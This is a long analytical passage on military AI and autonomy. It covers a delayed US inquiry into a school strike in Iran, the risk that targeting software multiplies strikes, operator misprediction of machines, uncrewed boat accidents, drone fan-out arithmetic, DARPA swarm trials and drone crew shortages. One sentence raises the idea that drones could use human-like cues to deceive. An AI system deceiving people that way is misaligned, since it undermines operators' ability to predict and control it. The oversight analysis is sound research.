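Cohen writes that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Centcom has held it since. By early July, nobody had asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another of Cohen's sources said both could have run at the same time.

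In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, as reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, and that the attack was a war crime, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The US government rejected the report.

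Just Security's analysis, written before the later leaks, called a war-crimes prosecution unlikely because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The reported warnings that the data was old make recklessness easier to argue, although they did not identify the target as a school.

Pentagon officials now plan to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November 2026 midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but they have not made a final decision. Officials had described the report as nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still says the investigation is ongoing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, so the Pentagon could also delay that handover by leaving the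 report unfinished.

### More targets, even if every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany are more worried about what happens when the targets are right than about wrong targets like the one at Minab. The laws of war don't oblige an army to attack everything it lawfully could. Armies usually hold back, sometimes for moral or tactical reasons and sometimes because they can't find or strike that many targets.

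Software weakens the last of these limits. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Over a year the system would produce 18,250, about 180 times as many. If the army strikes most of them, the destruction could be far greater even though each attack is legal. He argues that the risk is highest where the two sides are so hostile that moral and practical reasons for restraint have little effect.

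This argument holds even if accuracy improves. Suppose software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place, but the army carries out four times as many strikes. It will then hit twice as many wrong places as before, and the lawful strikes will also do more incidental harm in total.

The main objection is that armies in a bitter urban war might strike just as widely without the software. Shereshevsky himself raises this as an open question and says the argument rests on theory rather than evidence. Reporting from Gaza partly supports the objection, because an order that raises the permitted number of civilian deaths widens a campaign whatever tools the army uses. In Iran, too, the demand for a huge opening assault came from political leaders.

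Leaders can demand only what they think their forces can deliver. If a staff needs weeks to prepare 1,000 targets, a government that wants to strike tomorrow must settle for fewer. Software that does the work in minutes removes that limit. The effect should be smaller for fixed sites, which staff can list years in advance, and larger in a long war, when an army uses up its list and needs new targets every day. Comparing how many targets an army struck before and after it adopted the software would help measure the effect, provided that its orders and its enemy had not changed at the same time.

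Shereshevsky and Shany propose tightening the rule on proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. One version would presume a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define, and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its soldiers among civilians. Officers could also come to treat a fixed number as an allowance and approve any strike below it.

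## Why operators mispredict autonomous machines

Someone supervising a drone or an uncrewed boat has to judge whether the machine's output is correct, as a lawyer does with a target file, but also has to predict what the machine will do next, sometimes before anything looks wrong. The prediction can fail when the operator is mistaken about the machine's current state, the scene differs from the software's training data, the operator expects the machine to reason like a person, or another system changes the situation.

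### Mode confusion

In older autopilots, the mode usually changed only when the pilot changed it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, pointed out that newer cockpit systems also change modes by themselves, for example when the aircraft reaches a target or a safety limit. Pilots have to track changes that nobody in the cockpit ordered.

Levelling off is a good example. Suppose a pilot sets a climb of 2,000 feet per minute and a target altitude of 10,000 feet. At about 9,500 feet the autopilot switches into a "capture" mode and starts to level off. The pilot wants a gentler ride and reduces the climb rate to 1,000 feet per minute. On some airliners of that period, this input cancelled the capture and returned the autopilot to its climb mode with no altitude at which to stop, so the aircraft would climb past 10,000 feet. A minute earlier,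 the same input would have been harmless. A technician who tested the autopilot afterwards would find no fault, because it had worked as designed.

In an earlier experiment with 20 airline pilots, Sarter and Woods found that the pilots' difficulties came mostly from losing track of the mode and not fully understanding how the system's functions affected one another. Weak feedback adds to the problem, since a mode change may appear only as a few new letters on a display.

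Mode confusion also brought down a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was flying it from a ground station with two similar consoles. A lever controlled the engine's fuel on the console flying the aircraft, but the same lever adjusted the camera's iris on the console running the camera. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control of the aircraft to the other one without first matching the lever positions, as the checklist required. The lever there was set for the camera, and in that position it cut off the fuel once the console took over the aircraft. The engine stopped, and the pilot saw the aircraft losing height without knowing why. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, attributed the crash to his failure to follow the checklist. The design also contributed, because it gave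 the same lever two functions.

According to Hawley, the 2003 order to bring the Patriot launchers to "ready" followed the same pattern, meaning "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another.

### Distribution shift

An operator could in principle look up the rules an autopilot follows, but software that learns from examples has no written rules to look up. Its developers show it many labelled images, and it adjusts itself until it separates them correctly, using whatever patterns work. Those patterns may have little to do with what a person would look for, and they may be absent from a scene that a person finds easy to interpret.

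Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a detection system on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to approach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. A human sentry would have noticed two Marines giggling under a box, but the system had learned what walking people look like. Anyone who had watched it detect Marines for days would have expected it to detect these too. The story shows how wrong a reasonable prediction can be, but it is an anecdote that a DARPA official told Scharre and gives no error rate.

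Operators cannot rely on software to report low confidence when a scene is unfamiliar. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes a US Air Force experiment with software that looked for missiles. The developers had trained the software on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its own confidence suggested 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

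The arithmetic inside many image classifiers makes this easier to understand. The software gives each possible label a score, then converts the scores into percentages that must add up to 100. With two labels, a common formula is

Confidence in label A = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Suppose a clear picture of a missile launcher scores 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "truck". The confidence in "launcher" is about 95%. Now suppose a fallen tree scores −6 for "launcher" and −9 for "truck", because it resembles neither. The confidence in "launcher" is again about 95%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. The percentage answers the question "launcher or truck?" and contains no information about whether the object is either one.

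A detector's confidence often falls in unfamiliar scenes, but an operator can't count on that. If 100 detections each had a confidence of 90%, a crew would expect about 10 mistakes, but at the accuracy Simpson described there would be about 75. A rule that sent only detections below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would catch none of those mistakes.

Operators notice some changes in conditions that make software less accurate more easily than others. They can see bad weather, in which Maven's accuracy fell below 30%, and become more careful. But a change in camera angle may look trivial to them, because a person easily recognises a missile from above and has no reason to suspect that the software can't.

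### Human-like expectations

When people can't see how a machine works, they have to explain its behaviour somehow, and the explanations they know best are about other people. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, argues that soldiers will therefore credit machines with human intentions and understanding. He relies on a psychological theory by Epley and colleagues, which holds that people do this more when human motives come readily to mind, when they badly want to reduce uncertainty, and when they lack human company. A soldier in a remote post whose life depends on an opaque machine could meet all three conditions.

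A drone wingman that loses its radio link may turn away to fly a pre-set route home. A fighter pilot who sees it turn may assume that it is reacting to a threat, such as an approaching missile, and turn too. That assumption would be reasonable if the wingman were human. Johnson also thinks people mistake speed and accuracy for tactical competence, so they may credit a drone that flies well with judgement it lacks.

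A change in the human role could make this worse. Hepworth and colleagues argue that as machines become more autonomous, people will move from controlling them to commanding them. A commander can leave the method to a human subordinate partly because each can guess how the other will interpret an order. It is doubtful that a commander and a machine can do the same.

The argument that operators mispredict machines because they expect them to behave like people is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, Johnson (2024) describes much of his discussion as speculative and the evidence linking such expectations to accidents as anecdotal. One of his examples is that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car ahead. People don't think brakes have intentions, so this example shows drivers relying too much on a machine without mistaking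 it for a person.

The best-documented military stories are about soldiers' attachment to robots. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, repeats a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier who, in tears, brought a wrecked robot to the repair shop and asked for "Scooby-Doo" to be put back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. These soldiers may have been attached to their robots and still known well what the robots would do.

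Johnson also makes a concession that limits his own argument. Teams work best when pilots can perceive and anticipate what the software is about to do, and he accepts that human-like cues can help with this. In the example of the wingman, a voice that announced "link lost, returning to base" would sound like a person and would correct the pilot's mistake. A voice that said "I don't like the look of this" would make it worse. What matters is whether the cue matches something the software is really doing. (An enemy could exploit the same habit. Johnson suggests that drones might one day use or suppress human-like cues in order to deceive.)

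#### Treating the machine as a working animal

Wood instead compares opaque machines to combat dogs, which are trainable and usually reliable but can still act against their handlers' wishes. He thinks people should see themselves as "handlers" of these machines. A soldier can't read a combat dog's mind, but manages by knowing the dog.

Training determines how an animal carries out an order as well as whether it obeys. Wood compares two Labradors told to fetch. The hunting dog bolts for the object with little regard for obstacles, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Somebody who knew only that both dogs "can fetch" would predict one of them badly. Similarly, two drones that can both reach a building may take very different routes, and their specifications may not reveal the difference.

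He advises that handlers start working with the machine while its developers are still training it. They should learn what data it uses, watch the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. After a mission, they should help diagnose faults and have a say in retraining. This would have helped with the missile-finding software, since a handler who had seen only oblique images during training might have been wary of a view from above.

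Wood argues that familiarity matters more than transparency, citing pet owners who trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would. But Wood concedes in a footnote that trust from familiarity may not translate directly into accurate prediction, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. This seriously weakens the comparison, because an owner who trusts a dog more than an expert does, without predicting its behavior any better, may well be over-trusting it.

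Wood recognises part of this danger. He warns handlers against giving machines all the trust and affection they feel for dogs, because armies buy such machines partly to lose them instead of people. He suggests pairing each handler with a particular AI program that can move between vehicles, so that a handler who loses a vehicle keeps the same partner. Yet he also wants handlers to regard the machine as a collaborator, whether or not it is an agent, and he expects every generation of soldiers to find it hard to balance bonding with detachment.

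He also notes that many vehicles can share one AI system, so one error can spread across all of them, whereas a frightened dog affects only its own patrol. A machine's mistakes may come from jamming or corrupted data rather than from fear, as a dog's might, so the handler has to watch for different signs. Software updates may matter even more, because they let engineers change a machine's behaviour overnight, while a dog changes slowly. After an update, part of what the handler has learned about the machine no longer applies.

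### Uncrewed boats and the links between systems

Even a handler who knows one machine very well could be surprised by what happens when it encounters another. Two accidents in US Navy tests in the summer of 2025 show how hard it can be to trace such a surprise to a single cause.

The first happened on 23 June. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat built by BlackSea Technologies when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Others rescued him, and he declined medical attention.

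The second came in July, off California, in a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another uncrewed boat hit it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* identified them by sight as a drifting Saronic Corsair and a moving BlackSea GARC, a small reconnaissance craft.

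A single unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

| Possible cause | June, boat under tow | July, collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software fault | Reported only in general terms | The stalled boat had a software glitch |
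| Human command | Someone sent an inadvertent command, according to The Maritime Executive; the Navy did not confirm it | Human error reported only in general terms |
| Links between systems | Communication breakdown between onboard and external software | The same general explanation |

The connections that failed in these reports were between pieces of software. Reuters did not report whether the two boats were supposed to exchange messages, or whether anyone had told the moving boat's software that the other one had stopped. The collision could be explained by a missing message between the boats, by a failure to update the moving boat's software, or by a sensor that did not detect the stationary boat.

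Links between software from different companies can fail even if each product works as its makers intended. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the external software signals a boat to stop by no longer sending commands, while the onboard system keeps the last throttle setting when it receives no commands. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they keep the boat moving at speed when its operators expect it to slow down. Testing either product alone would not reveal the problem. The reporting doesn't show that this happened in either accident, though it would fit the description of a communication breakdown.

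After the collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the external software, according to two of Reuters's sources. The pause is weak evidence that L3Harris was at fault, because the Pentagon did not explain its decision. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

Stopping is not always safe, even though a stationary boat may seem to need less watching. In a civilian accident on Lake Erie in August 2024, a recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over a 16-foot research boat that was holding its position. The research boat's remote pilot was working from home with the navigation cameras off. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that investigators thought the boat was hard to see, with one foot of hull above the water in three-foot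 waves, and found that its operators had not monitored it adequately in "hold mode".

Both programmes continued after the 2025 accidents. In July 2026 US forces used three Corsairs to strike a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat. The GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise the same month, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Operators can run GARCs individually or as a swarm, which makes the links between systems more important.

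### What operators and designers could have known

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert, destroying the aircraft but hurting nobody. The model was one of two uncrewed jets that the US Air Force was considering to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. A safety review by the Air Force and the maker, General Atomics, found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

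Better training would probably not have helped a pilot to predict this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the jet has two layers of software. The mission software, or "AI pilot", turns a person's basic directions into manoeuvres, and the autopilot flies the jet. The fault was in the autopilot, so someone who understood the mission software perfectly could still have been surprised.

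The fault surprised the designers too, but it may still have been foreseeable. Engineers routinely calculate an aircraft's weight and balance, and this looks like an ordinary mistake in new software. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), General Atomics' president, David Alexander, says the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties. That autopilot was for long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard, whereas the new fighter autopilot had flown about 43 times.

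Forty-three flights are too few to rule out even a common fault. An autopilot that failed on 7% of flights would still have about a 1 in 23 chance of completing 43 in a row without failing. The Air Force defends this approach by arguing that it is better to take risks in testing than in operations, which is reasonable when there are no people under the aircraft. Flights resumed on 21 May after a software update, and by December the YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*).

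The mode errors were different because somebody already knew the rule. The designers of the altitude capture knew what would cancel it, and the Nogales checklist covered the levers. Better knowledge could have prevented both surprises if the pilot recalled it at the right moment, but a rule that matters once a year is hard to recall. The June boat accident may also be a mode error, if an inadvertent command was enough to start an engine under tow.

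Designers of learned software can often foresee the kind of failure but not the particular one. The Air Force developers knew which camera angle they had used and could have warned an operator to distrust results from other angles, but they could not have worked out the 25% figure without a test. DARPA's engineers might have guessed that some disguise would work, but they probably would not have predicted somersaults.

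The July collision is harder to classify. If the cause was a known fault in one boat, its maker could have warned the operators. If it was a mismatch between several companies' software, each company may have understood its own product but not how the products would work together. The companies would have had to compare their assumptions beforehand or run the boats together, as the Navy was doing when they collided, to discover such a mismatch. Better manuals for each boat would not have revealed it.

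## How many drones one person can supervise

Armed forces want one person to supervise many machines, which makes every prediction about a machine harder. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied the question in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, each drone usually had several people operating it, and in Ukraine this is often still the case. Engineers call the number of machines one person can supervise effectively *fan-out*.

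### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore acceptable performance, including time to work out what is wrong and, for some systems, which mode the drone is in.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, illustrate neglect time with a simple robot that travels in the compass direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The robot stops sooner among denser trees, so neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. It can also depend on the user, because someone who distrusts the robot will step in before it needs help.

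Suppose a drone flies acceptably for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. Each cycle lasts 150 seconds, and the drone takes up 30 of them, or one-fifth of the operator's time. The operator can therefore handle five such drones, provided that they need help one after another. In general,

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

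The 1 is the drone that the operator is dealing with while the other four fly unattended. (Olsen and Goodrich actually write "interaction effort" for the second quantity, because it is hard to tell from outside when a person is thinking about a robot.)

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so the user can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions might work alone for an hour and still have a low fan-out if writing the instructions takes half an hour.

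### Waiting for attention

Drones rarely need help in perfect rotation. If two need it at once, one has to wait. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from five to 120/60 + 1, which is three.

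Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones started with planned routes and targets. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and sometimes armed and fired the weapons. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of which drones needed them. Control by exception should shorten the waits, but including them still lowered the prediction by 36%.

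The correction counts the time a drone spends waiting as time taken from the operator. That is reasonable if she spends those 30 seconds hunting for the drone in trouble or remembering what it was doing. But a drone in a queue takes none of her time, because she is busy with another one. If queueing were the only cause of waiting, she could keep six drones in rotation. In each 180-second round, each drone would fly well for 120 seconds, wait for 30 and get her attention for 30.

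Whether one person can supervise three drones or six depends on what each drone is doing while it waits for attention. A drone can wait half a minute if it is circling over an empty field, but not if it is flying towards a friendly aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as a cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

The operator's workload is another reason to prefer the lower number. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed much worse. Five drones would keep the operator in the example busy all the time, four would take 80% of her time, and three would take 60%. A consultant quoted in Aerospace America suggested a similar limit based on NASA research on supervising aircraft remotely, saying that more than four per person "would be problematic". The operators in that research could focus on only one issue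 at a time.

### When jamming affects every drone

These formulas assume that the drones are independent, so that trouble with one doesn't make trouble with the others more likely. Jamming breaks that assumption. Suppose it cuts every drone's neglect time from 120 seconds to 30, perhaps because the drones lose satellite navigation and start to drift. Fan-out falls to 30/30 + 1, or two, before allowing for waiting.

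The table shows what happens to an operator who already has more than two drones in the air and attends to them in strict rotation. Each intervention still takes 30 seconds.

| Drones per operator | Wait per round, normal | Wait per round, jammed | Time flying acceptably alone, normal | Time flying acceptably alone, jammed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | None | None | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | None | 30 seconds | 80% | 33% |
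| 5 | None | 90 seconds | 80% | 20% |

The start of the jamming may be worse than the table suggests. If all five drones need help at the same moment, the operator doesn't reach the last one for two minutes.

One operator can supervise five drones without jamming but only two during it, so an average over the whole mission is misleading. If jamming lasts for a tenth of the mission, the average neglect time is 111 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 4.7. A planner who relied on that average might assign four drones to each operator and wrongly think this left a margin for safety. The enemy will also tend to jam the places it most wants to protect, so the operator is likely to be overloaded just when the drones are close to a target.

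### Steering a swarm

The operator of a swarm gives instructions to the group, and the drones decide among themselves how to carry them out. One instruction can move fifty drones as easily as five, so the operator's interaction time need not grow with the number of drones. The number of drones per person is therefore a poor measure of how hard the operator's job is.

A swarm can also do better when its operator leaves it alone for a while, contrary to the assumption that a machine does worse the longer it is ignored. According to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of the field, a swarm needs time to settle after one instruction before it is ready for another. An instruction given too early can therefore produce a worse result than the same instruction given later. Walker, Sycara and colleagues named this effect *neglect benevolence*.

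In an invented example, twelve drones are scattered over a wide area and pass instructions to one another over short-range radio. The operator tells them to gather, which takes 60 seconds, and then wants them to fly to a building another 60 seconds away. If he waits until they have gathered, all twelve receive the second instruction and arrive after 120 seconds. If he sends it after 20 seconds, only eight are close enough to receive it. They arrive after about 80 seconds, while the other four go to the old meeting point. The operator notices the gap at 80 seconds and redirects the missing four, which arrive at 140 seconds. Sending the second instruction early delays the full group by 20 seconds and requires an extra intervention.

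The effect of intervening in a swarm is hard to predict, because the same instruction can help or harm depending on how far the swarm has settled. The operator may not be able to judge this from a screen full of moving dots. The survey suggests estimating how settled the swarm is from the time since the last instruction, how closely the drones are keeping together and how accurately they are holding their direction. A display could show those figures, though the operator would still have to resist correcting a swarm that looks untidy.

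*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which swarms did best without an operator in simple surroundings but needed one among obstacles and narrow passages. Even there, too much operator control lowered performance because it prevented the swarm's own software from working.

A swarm may shrink or grow during a mission as drones crash, run low on power or return. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), workload appeared to stay high while a swarm slowly shrank, even though operators had fewer drones to watch. Building a swarm up slowly made the increase easier on the operator. Large, sudden changes cancelled both effects. Performance barely changed, but the operators were only monitoring. Assigning tasks and dealing with new problems would probably take more of their attention.

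### DARPA's swarm trials

The best field evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

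The swarm's commander worked in a closed room, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started its stages and added orders such as "surveil this building". Software usually chose which vehicles to send, and each vehicle planned its own route. The mission was to gather intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed tags stood in for hostile people, explosives and clues, and some could disable a vehicle that came too close.

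Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Two commanders took turns over the twelve shifts that produced data. On the main days, a shift had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, though not all were moving at once. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts were held in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

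Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) exceeded the overload threshold. As with jamming, difficult periods were worse than the average. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes the commander deployed 74 real vehicles, and 70 of 432 estimates (16.2%) showed overload. Commanders normally let vehicles that are blocking one another find their own way out, but this time the commander stepped in early, and workload rose. The trial didn't test whether waiting would have worked better, but it shows how an audience can tempt an operator to intervene.

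The longest unbroken overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came after most of the visitors had left. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. This resembles the main problem in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, where operators lost track of which drones needed their attention.

Some problems affected the whole swarm at once. The next day, the radio network kept failing for an hour and a half, and restarting it meant restarting all the vehicles. On another occasion, the positions on the display fell at least half a minute behind. The commander, who said afterwards that "we were flying blind," went on giving orders anyway.

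The two commanders could run a large swarm only because they did not have to supervise each vehicle. When the software could not choose the vehicles for a task, they said, they had to query them one by one. This was tedious, led to mistakes and left them unable to attend to anything else.

The trial shows that one expert can run a mission with a swarm of this size, but it is much weaker evidence of what ordinary soldiers could do, because both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The overload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single aircraft. Stress also seems to have raised some of the readings.

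The count of one person also leaves out the people who changed batteries, watched for hazards in the field and looked after communications. Two commanders ran the largest shift, which had 140 real vehicles, and divided the town between them. One felt this lowered his workload, but the other said it raised his, partly because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

A second OFFSET team, using different software, also had a single operator commanding a large swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that the operator could work for long periods while maintaining enough situation awareness. But hardware errors and insufficient automation sometimes prevented the operator from creating new tasks for the swarm, leaving vehicles idle. The team had not yet run a full user study.

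### Pilots directing uncrewed jets

The OFFSET commanders only had to run the swarm, whereas a fighter pilot directing uncrewed jets must also fly an aircraft and perhaps fight in it.

By the earlier arithmetic, the number of uncrewed jets a pilot can direct depends heavily on how much attention each one needs. Suppose his own aircraft takes 70% of his attention, leaving 30% for the jets. If each jet needs 30 seconds of attention after every 120 seconds alone, it takes 20% of his time, so he can direct one. If it needs only 10 seconds, it takes about 8%, and he can direct three. These figures assume a steady workload, but an attack on the formation would require him to attend more to his own aircraft and intervene more with the jets at the same time.

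The number of uncrewed jets in the air is less informative about how many a fighter pilot could direct than the time the pilot needs to notice a problem with one, work out what it is doing and redirect it while also flying a demanding mission. The YFQ-42A's crash and missile firing in 2026 do not settle how many jets a pilot could direct, because those times were not measured in either event.

### Launching drones and supervising their use of force

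A person who can launch a hundred drones with a single command may be able to supervise the use of force by only a few of them, because the person may have to judge each possible target separately.

Suppose one person launches 100 armed drones, and over the next ten minutes 20 of them each find a possible target. If each target takes 30 seconds to check, the operator has just enough time to check them all. If 40 drones each find a target, she can check only half of the targets in that time. Under control by consent, the other 20 drones must wait, and some targets may escape. Under control by exception, those drones may attack before anyone has looked at their targets. The number of decisions sets the limit here, so 100 drones that find two targets between them may be easier to supervise than five drones that find ten each.

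Targets that appear together are even harder to handle. If ten drones find targets at the same moment, the last drone waits four and a half minutes before the operator starts checking its target. The batteries of OFFSET's flying drones lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so a drone already low on charge might have to return before the operator got to it.

OFFSET did not test this kind of supervision. If a camera read a tag correctly, the software looked up what the tag stood for, so the commander never had to decide from a blurred picture whether someone was hostile. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors might raise the commander's workload. Live video might help a commander judge who is hostile, but in earlier exercises the team had found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and bandwidth was limited. Vehicles inside buildings were out of contact.

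*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in civil emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends on conditions such as what operators can see, how the system shows its uncertainty, and whether operators can override it. The OFFSET commander with the delayed display had the authority to order any vehicle to stop, but the positions he saw were half a minute old, so he could not be sure which vehicle needed to stop or whether the order would come in time.

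## Remotely piloted drones and the strain on their crews, 2001 to 2021

The Predator and the larger Reaper, which the US Air Force flew over Afghanistan and Iraq, needed many people for each aircraft, whereas one commander in DARPA's trials could run a swarm of a hundred vehicles. A pilot flew the drone and a sensor operator ran its cameras, usually from a base in the United States. Intelligence staff and commanders took part from other places, sometimes on another continent.

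### What the drones offered

Predators could watch one house all day, which a fighter pilot couldn't do, because each could circle for many hours and another could replace it when it had to leave. The drone also carried missiles, so the crew that found a target could strike it without waiting for a jet that might arrive too late. The crew flew it remotely, so they weren't killed or captured if it crashed.

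Most crews stayed at home. A small team overseas handled take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission by satellite. The Air Force could therefore shift its effort from one country to another without moving the pilots, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

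The Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps a drone over a target around the clock and generally takes four aircraft, a control station and satellite links, according to Defense One's *Air Force Trims Drone Ops to Get Workforce ‘Healthy’* (2015). GAO's figures show how fast the number of patrols grew and how the Air Force found the pilots.

| Fiscal year | Patrols | How the Air Force found pilots |
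| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 1 | Borrowed pilots of crewed aircraft |
| 2004 | 6 | The same |
| 2007 | 15 | Extended those pilots' assignments and called up reserves |
| 2008 | 28 | Froze their assignments and delayed opening a weapons school |
| 2010 | 44 | Created a separate career for drone pilots |
| 2011 | 50 | Called up more reserves and cut the capacity of training units |
| 2013 | 65 | Ended a pause in growth meant for rebuilding the training units |

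(Defense One dates the peak of 65 to May 2014, and GAO also describes the Air Force as still growing towards that number in 2013.)

In 2006 the Pentagon expected to fly 21 Predator patrols by 2010, but in 2007 commanders were already asking for more. The Air Force tried to refuse some requests because it was short of crews, but the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, overruled some of the refusals. Commanders got the video from each extra patrol without having to find the pilots, which probably helps explain why they kept asking. General Herbert Carlisle, who led the Air Force's combat command, called the drone force "a victim of its own success" in testimony to senators in 2016.

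### The crew shortage and the 2015 cut

A 2008 Air Force study concluded that each patrol needed 10 pilots. Squadrons had between 7 and 8.5 per patrol, and at times only 6. If one pilot flies at a time, covering a patrol's 168 hours a week takes about 17 hours at the controls per pilot with 10 pilots and 28 hours with 6.

Those hours leave out briefings, paperwork, training and leave. In Air Force surveys that GAO cites, over 57% of drone personnel said they worked more than 50 hours a week. The study also left out work such as take-offs, landings and safety evaluations. Air Force officials admitted that even ten pilots were probably too few.

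The figure of ten pilots per patrol covers only those in the squadron. Counting commanders, staff and other support posts, the Air Force thought it needed 1,600 to 1,650 pilots for 65 patrols, or about 25 for each. In December 2013 it had 1,366. These numbers exclude the sensor operator needed alongside each pilot at the controls, as well as analysts and mechanics.

The shortage prolonged itself because the Air Force took instructors away from teaching to fly missions. General Larry Spencer, its second most senior officer, said the service was flying 65 patrols with the resources for 55, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By his account, 40% of drone instructors were also flying real missions, and drone crews flew three times as many hours as crews of piloted aircraft. In 2015 the Air Force was training 180 drone pilots a year and needed 300. Pilots already in squadrons also missed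 training. In the records GAO sampled from seven units, only 35% of pilots had completed the training for all their missions.

In a memo that The Washington Times (2015) reported, Carlisle warned of a "perfect storm" of rising demand, fewer recruits and more departures. In May the Air Force announced a "reset", along with bonuses and more use of reserves and contractors (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force moves to bring about RPA mission relief*, 2015). It cut patrols from 65 to 60, a reduction of only 8%, which still left five more than Spencer had said the service could support. Requests for drones were meanwhile at an all-time high, according to FlightGlobal.

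Hiring did not end the shortage of drone crews either. GAO's *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020) reports that the Air Force had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded posts in its attack-drone units in August 2015, a shortfall of 22%. By September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots, 45% more, but the number of posts had risen to 1,652, so the shortfall was still 20%. The shortfall of sensor operators grew from under 10% in 2016 to 28% in 2019, and contractors were offering them two to four times their military pay.

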